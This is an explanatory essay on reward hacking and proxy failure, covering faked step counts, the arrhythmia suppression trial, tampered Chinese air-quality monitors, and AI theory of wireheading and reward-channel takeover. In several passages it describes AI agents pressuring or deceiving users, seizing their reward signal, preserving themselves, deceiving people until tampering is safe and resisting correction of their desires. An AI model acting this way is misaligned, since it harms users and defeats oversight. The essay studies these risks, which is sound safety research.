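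An agent could also manipulate the user's feedback. If reported satisfaction determines the reward function, an agent that plans ahead may gain by pressuring the user to report satisfaction or by hiding what it is doing. Silver suggested on a podcast that the system could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness. Byrnes replies that an agent could force people to give the right signals, or modify people so that they give them. Rewarding the agent only for progress over the next hour might reduce the incentive for such plans, but it would prevent the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

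Silver and Sutton's scheme addresses some problems. Grounded signals let an agent benefit from good advice that an expert would have marked down. User feedback can correct a badly chosen measurement, as with the injured knee, and can discourage tampering that the user notices. This may address most problems with an assistant that can only send messages. But feedback works only if the user can see the problem and report it before the harm is permanent, which a sedated user can't do.

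### People who fake their steps

Boing Boing's *Cheap phone rocker for boosting your daily step count* (2019) describes gadgets, costing about two dollars, that rock a phone so that its pedometer counts steps. Some insurers in China give discounts to people who consistently reach a daily step count. CBS 58's *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system* reports that a man in the United States told CBS News he had put his company-issued tracker in a sock and run it in a dryer without heat. The tracker counted 11,000 steps in an hour and a half, and his step count could lower his insurance payments.

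Putting the tracker on a dog is another popular method. Fortune (2016) reported that a dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day, and that people had also collected steps by riding a horse, playing the piano and whisking batter. These anecdotes show that some people will tamper with a sensor for a modest reward, using things they have at home, but they don't show how common cheating is.

*Nearly cheat-proof smartphone knows if you're faking activity* (2016) describes how researchers at Northwestern University trained phones to distinguish real activity from fake, such as someone shaking the phone while lying on the couch. But Sohrab Saeb, one of the researchers, says in the North Dallas Gazette that the system can't recognise a tracker attached to a dog. The dog really is walking, so the tracker works properly but measures the wrong thing, like a barometer under one of Armstrong's small domes.

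In the insurance cases, the person wearing the tracker is cheating someone else. Asking whether the wearer is satisfied wouldn't expose this, since a customer who gets a discount by using a phone rocker has no reason to complain. Silver and Sutton's user asked for help with their own fitness, so they would gain little from fake steps. The agent could still gain, because it is rewarded for recorded steps and doesn't suffer the effects of poor fitness.

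### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Measurements can fail even when they are accurate and nobody is cheating. One of the clearest examples in medicine involves heart attack survivors. Those who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the extra beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors therefore had good reason to hope that drugs that suppressed the beats would save lives.

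The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who, after a heart attack, had at least six premature beats per hour and mild symptoms or none. The researchers first tried up to three drugs on each patient (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the beats became rarer. One of the drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 patients, or 75%. The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to receive an active drug or a placebo.

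| Outcome after an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |

The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died by the final analysis, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of higher mortality.

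Here the proxy failed even though no agent tampered with the measurement. The monitors worked, and the drugs suppressed premature beats. But a heart can have few premature beats because it is healthy or because a drug has changed how it conducts electricity, and the drugs made these patients more likely to die. The result may not apply to everyone with a heart condition, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines have extended it too far beyond people who have had heart attacks.

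The trial also suggests that user feedback can miss harm. The patients had few symptoms to report, and their doctors would have struggled to detect the harm. A doctor treating 20 such patients with encainide or flecainide would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months, compared with 0.6 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting the harm took a placebo group and about 1,500 patients. A fitness agent that learns from one user's satisfaction would have no comparable evidence.

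### If wellbeing is a brain state

Some philosophers would deny that acting directly on the brain is cheating. Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Pleasure is an experience, and experiences seem to depend entirely on what happens in the brain. If a drug puts someone's brain into exactly the state it would be in during a happy afternoon with friends, the person feels just as good. Pleasure that someone feels can't be fake in the way that a step recorded by a tracker can be when nobody took it.

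Doctors already relieve labour pain by blocking nerve signals with an epidural, which doesn't stop the contractions, and people regard this as treatment rather than tampering with a measurement. For a hedonist, the brain state is the goal, so producing it directly is success. *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017) develops this kind of view into a programme for ending suffering by changing its biology. Pearce would prefer people to keep having better and worse moments, all of them pleasant, rather than feel uniform bliss.

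The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The machine can give people any experiences they want while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and they will believe the experiences are real. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life. We want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct. If these things matter in themselves, wellbeing is more than a pleasant brain state.

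Hedonists can reply that people refuse to plug in for other reasons, such as doubts about whether the machine would work or an attachment to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in a 2010 paper. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. This suggests that people resist plugging in partly because they prefer the familiar. But about half chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, which is surprising if they cared only about pleasure. A hedonist could still argue that they were mistaken about what is good for them.

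Rejecting hedonism doesn't remove the incentive to alter brains. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires may find it easier to change what people want than to satisfy their current, conflicting desires. It could rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. A machine that had to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone.

Even if hedonism is true, a designer still has to identify the right brain state. In the 1980s, the obvious choice would have been dopamine, which, as Robinson and Berridge recall, most researchers then thought produced pleasure. If they are right that it produces wanting instead, a machine built to maximise dopamine could have created a great deal of wanting and little pleasure. The current candidate is activity in the hedonic hotspots, which belong to a circuit that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*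 describes as small, fragile and separate from the large dopamine system. Much of the evidence for the hotspots comes from rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes. A machine that maximised hotspot activity would push human brains far beyond the conditions in which anyone has checked that this activity accompanies pleasure.

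## Air-quality monitors and the officials judged by them

China's central government wants cleaner air, and for decades it has judged city officials partly by the readings of particular instruments at known sites. These readings can affect whether officials are promoted. Officials have falsified records, blocked instruments and cleaned the air only around the monitors. Economists have estimated the effects of some of these practices by comparing official readings with satellite data.

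### How the central government scored cities

In the 2000s, major cities reported a daily air pollution index that combined readings for three pollutants. PM10, meaning particles up to 10 micrometres across, usually determined the result. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe how the government turned these days into points for 2006–2010. Air quality was worth 20% of a city's environmental grade. A city received all 20 points if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, with p as the share of blue-sky days,

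points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%.

Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about 0.1 points. A day with an index of 100 counted as much as a day with perfectly clean air, while a day at 101 didn't count at all, so a city just over 100 could gain a full day's credit from a tiny change in the figure. Blue-sky days also counted towards a "model city" award. Chen, Jin and colleagues report in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that, to qualify, a city needed blue-sky days on 80% of days from 2003 and 85% from 2007.

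The cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central authority, which did not check them. An official could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number without tampering with a monitor.

### Falsified records

Ghanem and Zhang looked for signs of this in confidential daily figures from 113 cities for 2001–2010. If nobody alters the figures, days just below the blue-sky limit should be about as common as days just above it, because no city can control its pollution exactly. Driving bans and factory closures can push more days below the limit, but they shouldn't produce a sharp break at it. The PM10 figures had such a break in about half of the cities, but the figures for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined the index, did not. Suspicious PM10 reports were more likely on days with good visibility, when a low figure would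 have seemed plausible.

This test detects only cheating near the limit. A city that cut every figure by a fifth would pass.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) measures under-reporting more fully, which was possible because the government changed the monitoring system. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were usually worse than the official ones, and public distrust grew. Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the stations to a network that sends readings to Beijing in real time. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so a jump in reported PM10 when a city joined the network would suggest that officials had been lowering the figures somewhere between the instrument and the report.

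The researchers compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after each city's switch to automated monitoring, allowing for season and weather. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), or 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from US consulates did not jump. The rise was even larger, at 57 µg/m³, in cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline, which suggests that it was not caused by cities choosing convenient dates.

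The rise varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities that the researchers could assess individually, 33 had a statistically significant rise, and in 12 the estimated rise was more than 75 µg/m³. Poorer cities and more polluted ones under-reported more. Before automation, residents may have lacked a reason to protect themselves. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled afterwards, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

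Automation made it much harder to falsify a record. Readings reached Beijing before a local official could edit them, stations had to report for at least 20 hours a day instead of 12, and the system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. Officials were still scored by the readings, and anyone who wanted a lower number now had to interfere with the air that reached the instrument.

In countries with very different governments, missing data can also make the air look cleaner than it is. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors in the United States. One in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on pollution-alert days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

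### Cotton in the samplers

The Chang'an district station in Xi'an, in northwest China, sent readings to the national monitoring centre every hour. A company from another city maintained it under contract with the environment ministry, and the rules forbade unauthorised entry. On 4 February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get the key and memorise the password, according to InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of the court case.

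Li began stuffing cotton into the samplers the next day. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that he and three other employees tampered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March. Li told the court that He Limin, director of the district's environmental bureau, had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

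The court compared the station's PM10 readings with those of its neighbours:

| Time | Chang'an station (µg/m³) | Nearby stations (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 pm to 10 pm | 361 → 213 | 316 → 361 |
| 6 March, 4 pm to 5 pm | 188 → 426 | 318 → 310 |
| 6 March, 5 pm to 7 pm | 426 → 309 | 310 → 304 |

The sudden rise on 6 March may have happened because someone removed the cotton. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) cites a report that the Xi'an officials sometimes unblocked the samplers when readings became too low and blocked them again when pollution rose.

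Staff at the national centre noticed the low figures in an audit on 5 March. Two of Li's subordinates then deleted surveillance footage from the station. The ministry had already published the false hourly readings. It also used them to rank 74 cities and reported the rankings to the State Council, China's cabinet.

In June 2017 the court sentenced five officials to between 15 and 22 months in prison. He Limin, who argued that he had only acquiesced, got 19 months. The court convicted them all of disrupting a computer information system, although the tampering consisted of stuffing cotton into an air sampler. It reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of the system, so obstructing the airflow corrupted the system's data. The court relied on a legal interpretation that covers interference with sampling. Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that China's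 top court and prosecutors had made such tampering a crime in December 2016.

Cameras did not prevent tampering either. In Xi'an's Yanliang district, an official carried two samplers out of the cameras' view and put cotton balls in them. Two days later the station recorded about 15 µg/m³ of PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across), while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much. Comparing the stations exposed the tampering, and two officials went to prison.

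### Mist cannons and cleaner neighbourhoods

Tampering continued after the Xi'an verdict. In Linfen, a city in coal-producing Shanxi province, people interfered with six monitoring stations nearly 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, according to SHINE's *Shanxi city clears the air over pollution*. A court convicted 16 people over the tampering.

Others sprayed water at the monitoring stations. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that the ministry found spraying at nine stations in seven cities in December and January. In Changde, seven people entered a station and two of them sprayed the equipment. Elsewhere, officials used mist cannons, usually mounted on trucks, which spray fine droplets to bring down dust. In Shizuishan, in the northwest, a cannon operated for four days around a station on the roof of the environmental bureau. *Frozen water offers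 evidence of deception* (Zheng, 2018) describes how the water froze on the side of the building.

Engineers estimate that mist cannons can reduce PM10 by 20% and PM2.5 by 5%, according to the news site Sixth Tone. The two sanitation managers responsible for the truck in Shizuishan received public warnings, a much lighter penalty than the prison terms in Xi'an. In a similar case in the city of Xinyu, the ministry explained that local leaders "felt great pressure about the air quality assessment" (Zheng, 2018, *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data*).

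Spraying a mist cannon around an air-quality monitor is like putting one of Armstrong's small domes around a barometer, so it is sensor tampering. Stuffing cotton into a sampler is too. Falsifying a report changes the stored reading without touching the sensor.

Cleaning up the whole neighbourhood around a station is harder to classify, because residents breathe better air. Ghanem and Zhang do not count temporary factory closures as manipulation, because the closures actually reduce pollution. But a clean neighbourhood around a station can make the average reading misrepresent air quality across the city.

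*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite estimates of PM2.5 across China from 2008 to 2017 to see where the air improved after monitoring was automated. Pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell by 3.2% relative to areas without monitors. The effect on cities as a whole was small and not statistically significant. Satellites also detected signs of industrial activity 10.1% less often near the monitors. They detected higher humidity there too, which spraying water would produce.

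The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that openly planned measures specifically near monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. Cities that had manipulated their data before automation had larger gaps afterwards between monitored and unmonitored areas. This suggests that some officials, once they could no longer edit the data, turned to the next easiest way to lower the readings.

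One of Armstrong's commenters doubted that any simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. Clean zones a few kilometres across resemble such domes, and officials had an ordinary reason to create them, because cleaning a whole city is expensive and blocking a sampler can lead to prison.

### Contracts for the firms that run the monitors

After automation, local bureaus still operated and maintained most stations. During 2016 the ministry handed nearly 1,500 of them to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid itself. It spread each firm's stations across several provinces to make the firm less likely to form close ties with local officials.

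Fisman and colleagues found that cities then began giving these firms other work. The researchers used 431 procurement contracts from 2015 to 2018 to compare the firm that ran a city's stations with the other five firms. After the reform, the chance that a city had a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms, from a base of 12.5%. The increase occurred mainly in cities whose party secretary, the top local official, was young enough to be promoted at the next national congress. The age limit was 57 by convention, and the effect dropped sharply at 58.

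After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, while satellite estimates showed no significant change. The researchers infer that the firms lowered the readings in return for the contract, but have no direct evidence of how. The satellite estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a small real improvement. Reported pollution did not start to fall until the contract was signed, which makes it less likely that cities were rewarding firms whose readings were already low.

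Penalties for air pollution also became more common for plants 30–45 kilometres from a station, but not for plants within 15 kilometres, which tended to be larger and dirtier. A city that can influence its monitoring firm has less reason to clean up the air, even near the monitor.

This distortion is much smaller than the one that automation exposed. Reported PM10 rose after automation by 35% of its later average, whereas the contracts lowered readings by at most 5%. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different cities and years, but it suggests that making tampering harder removed most of the error. The remaining cheating required the cooperation of a firm that could lose business nationwide.

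### How much cleaner the air became

China's average PM2.5 fell 59%, from 68 µg/m³ in 2013 to 28 in 2025, according to official figures reported by the state news agency Xinhua (2026). If tampering had made every 2025 reading 5% too low, the true fall would still have been 57%. Larger distortions are possible, but they would have to be far larger than 5% to account for most of the decline.

Satellite data support the direction of the official trend more clearly than its size. In Greenstone and colleagues' data, haze decreased between 2011 and 2016, but official PM10 figures rose in 2012 and 2013 as cities stopped under-reporting. Later, the official figures overstated the improvement. Fisman and colleagues compared the worst pollution of each month from 2015 to 2018 and found that satellite estimates fell in late 2015 and then stayed level, while the stations reported a continuing decline.

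Tampering also seems to have prevented real improvements in some cities. Among cities that began with high pollution, satellite-measured PM2.5 fell by about 0.56 µg/m³ less in those that gave contracts to their monitoring firm. An earlier study estimated that real-time monitoring reduced PM2.5 by 0.42–0.86 µg/m³ on average, so the contracts may have cancelled most or all of that benefit. Both numbers are tiny compared with the official fall of 40 µg/m³, so better monitoring alone explains little of the improvement, although it helped the government see which cities needed stricter policies.

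Enforcement is still expanding. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that an environmental code that took effect in August 2026 explicitly bans interfering with sampling, altering monitoring conditions and fabricating records. In September the environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, and the ministry announced a campaign of self-inspections and spot checks. National Business Daily (2026) adds that officials will refer suspected crimes to the police. The campaign covers monitoring agencies in general, so it does not show how many city stations are affected by fraud.

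The temptation to tamper with monitors may also grow. In February 2026 the government set a stricter annual PM2.5 limit of 25 µg/m³ for most areas, which will apply in full after a transition period ending in December 2030. The 2025 national average was above that limit, so many cities will miss it unless their air gets cleaner or officials manipulate the readings.

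## Artificial agents that can set their own reward signal

An official who wants a lower pollution reading has to get cotton into a sampler or win over the firm that runs it, and may go to prison. AI theorists have asked what an agent would do if it could set its own reward signal without such obstacles or penalties. In their analyses, most such agents set the signal to its maximum and neglect everything else. Trained agents are harder to predict. In Metoyer's experiments, they neglected the task even though finishing it would have earned them more reward.

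### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place an imaginary device called a delusion box between an agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can reprogram it to show anything, such as a clean office or a reward of 1, without changing the world beyond the box.

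Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter ones more weight, and discards those that its observations contradict. It then takes the action with the highest expected score over the future. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows how an agent would pursue a goal if its intelligence were not a limit. According to *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on rewards to train it.

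For Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, the score is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. The agent programs the box to replace this number with 1 once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes that honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

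P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.7 on average, the agent switches by the time it is 77% sure of the box. If honest work earns only 0.2, 56% is enough. A harder task makes tampering attractive sooner, as in the one-step comparison with honest work.

The goal-seeking agent has to achieve its goal once, and each step of delay halves its score. The goal refers to the agent's observations, such as a view of a finished bridge, so the agent compares how long the bridge would take to build with how long the box would take to show one. If building takes ten steps and the box takes three, the agent uses the box if it puts the chance that the box exists above 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

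A third agent, the prediction-seeking agent, scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The world is complicated and the agent would make many errors predicting it, so it programs the box to show something simple forever.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designer intended. Its score rises as its observations rule out more of the worlds it might be living in. It learns nothing about the world outside the box from images its own program produces, so a box that blocks its view deprives it of information. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version that already knows its environment, and expect a learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems optimistic, since an agent that seeks only information would have reason to experiment on people.

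The result also depends on the agent's world. Ring and Orseau's worlds are deterministic programs, so every surprising observation rules out some possible worlds. Random noise is also surprising, but the agent learns nothing from it. In *AIXIjs*, the software demonstration of agents like these, two agents that sought unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring. An agent that valued observations by how much they changed its beliefs explored normally.

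Metoyer describes a similar result from Yuri Burda and colleagues, who gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and an action for changing the channel. The agent's reward was its own prediction error, so an unpredictable picture produced a high reward. The TV drastically slowed learning, although agents sometimes still learned to obtain the task's own reward. This is reward hacking without tampering, since the picture is real. But the agent can produce surprises at any time, so it has less reason to explore.

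*AIXIjs* also includes a simple version of the reinforcement-learning agent's choice. An agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. One blue tile lets it modify itself so that every observation carries the maximum reward. The agent searches normally until the blue tile is within the six steps it can plan ahead, then goes straight to it. After modifying itself, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does, and it does nothing useful.

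Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents use the delusion box, which lets them alter their own observations, because their scores depend on those observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining goals over the agent's model of the world instead.

### Why a tampering agent might not sit still

An agent that gives itself a perfect reward has nothing left to gain, but Ring and Orseau argue that it still has something to lose, so it may not be harmless. They consider a simple case in which the agent's own program is part of the world and can be altered. The program either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that makes the box show a reward of 0. An intact agent sets the box to 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its program is intact, and it maximises reward by preserving its own code.

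Ring and Orseau present this as an argument rather than a theorem, and it strictly applies only to an optimal agent that already knows its environment. The *AIXIjs* agent doesn't defend itself, presumably because nothing in its maze can take the reward away.

A reinforcement-learning agent can rewrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace the whole observation, so they can't see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, or make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

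*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to agents that have not yet tampered with their reward signal. If an agent expects to be able to tamper later, it has a reason to preserve itself, gain power and deceive people until it can do so safely. The paper compares such an agent to a grizzly bear that performs for fish and has no reason to continue once it understands where the fish come from.

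### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

One premise of the delusion box argument is that the agent's goal is the number it receives. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) begin with an agent that does not yet know its goal and treats reward as evidence of what that goal is.

In one example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that truthfully reports how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways: it is rewarded with the number on the box, or with the number the camera sees. Ordinarily these are the same. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows a lower number. The camera reads the card, and the agent receives a reward of 1.

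The designers meant the reward to represent the number on the box, but they cannot convey this by sending more rewards, because every reward passes through the camera. In general, a large reward for making people happy is also a large reward for causing someone to send a large reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the interpretation that the agent is being rewarded for causing the reward to be sent.

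They assume an agent that plans over the long term to achieve a goal it has learned in an unfamiliar environment. The rest of the argument needs six further assumptions:

1. The agent thinks of possible explanations for its rewards at least as well as a person would.
2. When it is uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of finding out and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended over the goal of controlling the physical reward channel.
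4. Testing which goal is right costs little, whichever turns out to be right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests its reward channel and then favours controlling it. The last two make this dangerous. The agent can always use more energy to make its reward a little more secure, and people would compete with it for that energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the outcome as an agent that leaves people no energy for things like growing food.

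The third assumption may not hold. A system that has read a lot of human writing has a detailed idea of a clean office before it receives any reward, which could bias it towards the intended goal. But it has also read about cameras, reward channels and wireheading. The fourth assumption fails if the designers are likely to notice the card in front of the camera and shut the agent down, though an agent that can test in secret would avoid detection.

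Designers could also build an agent to which the argument does not apply. Cohen and colleagues discuss several such designs and their concerns about each. One is a myopic agent, which considers only the near future and so has little time to benefit from seizing its reward channel. Another is an agent that imitates people instead of planning for reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines a short time horizon with physical confinement. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends if the operator opens the door. Events outside the room come too late to affect its reward, so it gains nothing from power in the outside world, though it could still gain by misleading the operator.

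### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Cohen and colleagues apply their six assumptions to an agent that plans to maximise whatever its reward turns out to measure. In a 2022 argument known by its slogan, "reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner denies that training will usually produce such an agent.

In the training methods he discusses, the algorithm responds to a reward by strengthening the computations that led to the agent's action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot was processing images of trash and cans, so training strengthens its responses to those images. These responses need not involve the button. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then it judges plans by how much trash they put away. A plan to keep pressing the button scores badly,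 especially since the presses would train the robot to care about pressing instead of trash.

One objection is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mainly pursue other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but only if it explores far more thoroughly than a real agent could, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

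Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, and he limits his main claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from rewards without having it predict the consequences of its actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Critics point to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that succeeded AlphaGo. It searches possible future moves for ones that lead to a win, which earns reward.

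AlphaZero is a good counterexample to the slogan, but it has no way to tamper with its reward because it searches within the rules of a board game, which contain no computers or reward registers. A program that plans to maximize reward will consider tampering only if its world model includes the machinery that produces the reward. Agents that carry out tasks on ordinary computers are much more likely to have such a model.

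In 2022 Turner thought that an agent would form its goals before it learned what reward was. He has since conceded that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

Byrnes takes a position between Turner's and Cohen's in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. As in his account of why people avoid drugs, he argues that reward gradually shapes what a learner wants. The longer an agent learns, the more closely its desires match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. Byrnes therefore expects continued learning to push agents towards reward hacking, of which wireheading is a special case.

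But he doesn't think an agent will necessarily tamper with the reward signal itself. Suppose it gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it fully understands the wiring, because its desires formed around the button. If it did short the wire once, the reward would change its desires and it would want to do so again.

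One critic thinks this balance is too delicate. A dull agent would be content with a video of the button, while one slightly cleverer than the designer intended would pursue the wire instead of the button. Byrnes replies that the agent would soon lose interest in the video because no reward follows it. He also argues that learning about the wire wouldn't by itself make the agent want to tamper with it, just as people don't get addicted to a drug by learning how it works.

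An agent that understands this may deliberately avoid certain experiences, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". It is useful if the programmers like the agent's existing desires, but dangerous if the agent is protecting desires they want to correct. Programmers could instead stop updating the agent's desires at some point while letting it keep learning about the world. The agent would then have to apply its old desires to situations and concepts it had never met in training, and Byrnes admits he has no good solution to this problem.

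Turner and Byrnes both think a lot depends on when an agent first tampers with its reward signal. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee how pressing the button would affect the agent itself. If the agent presses the button by accident before then, training will reinforce the pressing.

### A capped reward with a reset action

Metoyer's agents could tamper with their reward signal from their first step. Metoyer trained them with PPO, one of the model-free methods Turner had in mind, and gave them a type of reward that some researchers consider relatively safe.

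The reward imitates bodily needs such as hunger. An agent rewarded for reducing hunger gains nothing more once it is full, unlike an agent that receives a point for every diamond, which always gains from one more. Such rewards are called homeostatic, after the body's tendency to keep conditions such as temperature steady. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö are among those who have proposed bounded, homeostatic goals as a safer choice, because they give an agent less reason to take extreme actions. Metoyer asked whether the bound also protects the reward from tampering.

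The agents worked in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success paid

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed),

so solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, was worth about 0.98. Failure paid nothing.

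Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while grasping or opening something lowers the corresponding need by 1, which always empties it. The agent's overall drive, D, is the sum of the squares:

D = explore² + grasp² + open².

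The reward for satisfaction at each step is the drive, D, before the step minus D after it. At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key at once would reduce the grasp need to zero and earn a reward of about 0.25. If the needs grow and the agent does nothing about them, the reward is negative.

Metoyer then turned an action that otherwise did nothing into a reset, which sets all three needs to zero. The reset changes the numbers that the reward function reads, but not the function itself. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75.

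### Why the satisfaction reward cannot exceed 0.75

Over an episode of n steps, the rewards for satisfaction add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ.

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last terms remain. The drive is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75. Pressing the reset only sets a later value of D to zero, which doesn't affect the proof.

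Suppose an agent presses at the start and then waits until each need has grown back to 0.1. The drive is now 0.03, and the agent has lost 0.03 in reward while waiting. A second press restores exactly 0.03, so repeating this cycle gives the agent no net reward beyond the first press.

PPO counts later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, by a factor γ of 0.99 per step. The total is then

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Dₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ.

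Everything subtracted from D₀ is zero or positive, so the limit is still 0.75. An agent that fails the task gets no task reward, so it cannot earn more than 0.75 in total, whatever it does with the reset.

Solving the task earns much more. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of each task, found the shortest solution to each layout and replayed it with the needs included. In DoorKey, with the needs growing by 1/160 per step, the shortest solution earned at least 1.42 without the reset. The best routes with the reset included one or two presses before the task was solved, and earned at least 1.48. The reset was therefore worth very little to an agent that acted well. In a simplified version of the grid, it added 0.012 to the best possible return at this growth rate and 0.048 when the needs grew by 1/40 per step.

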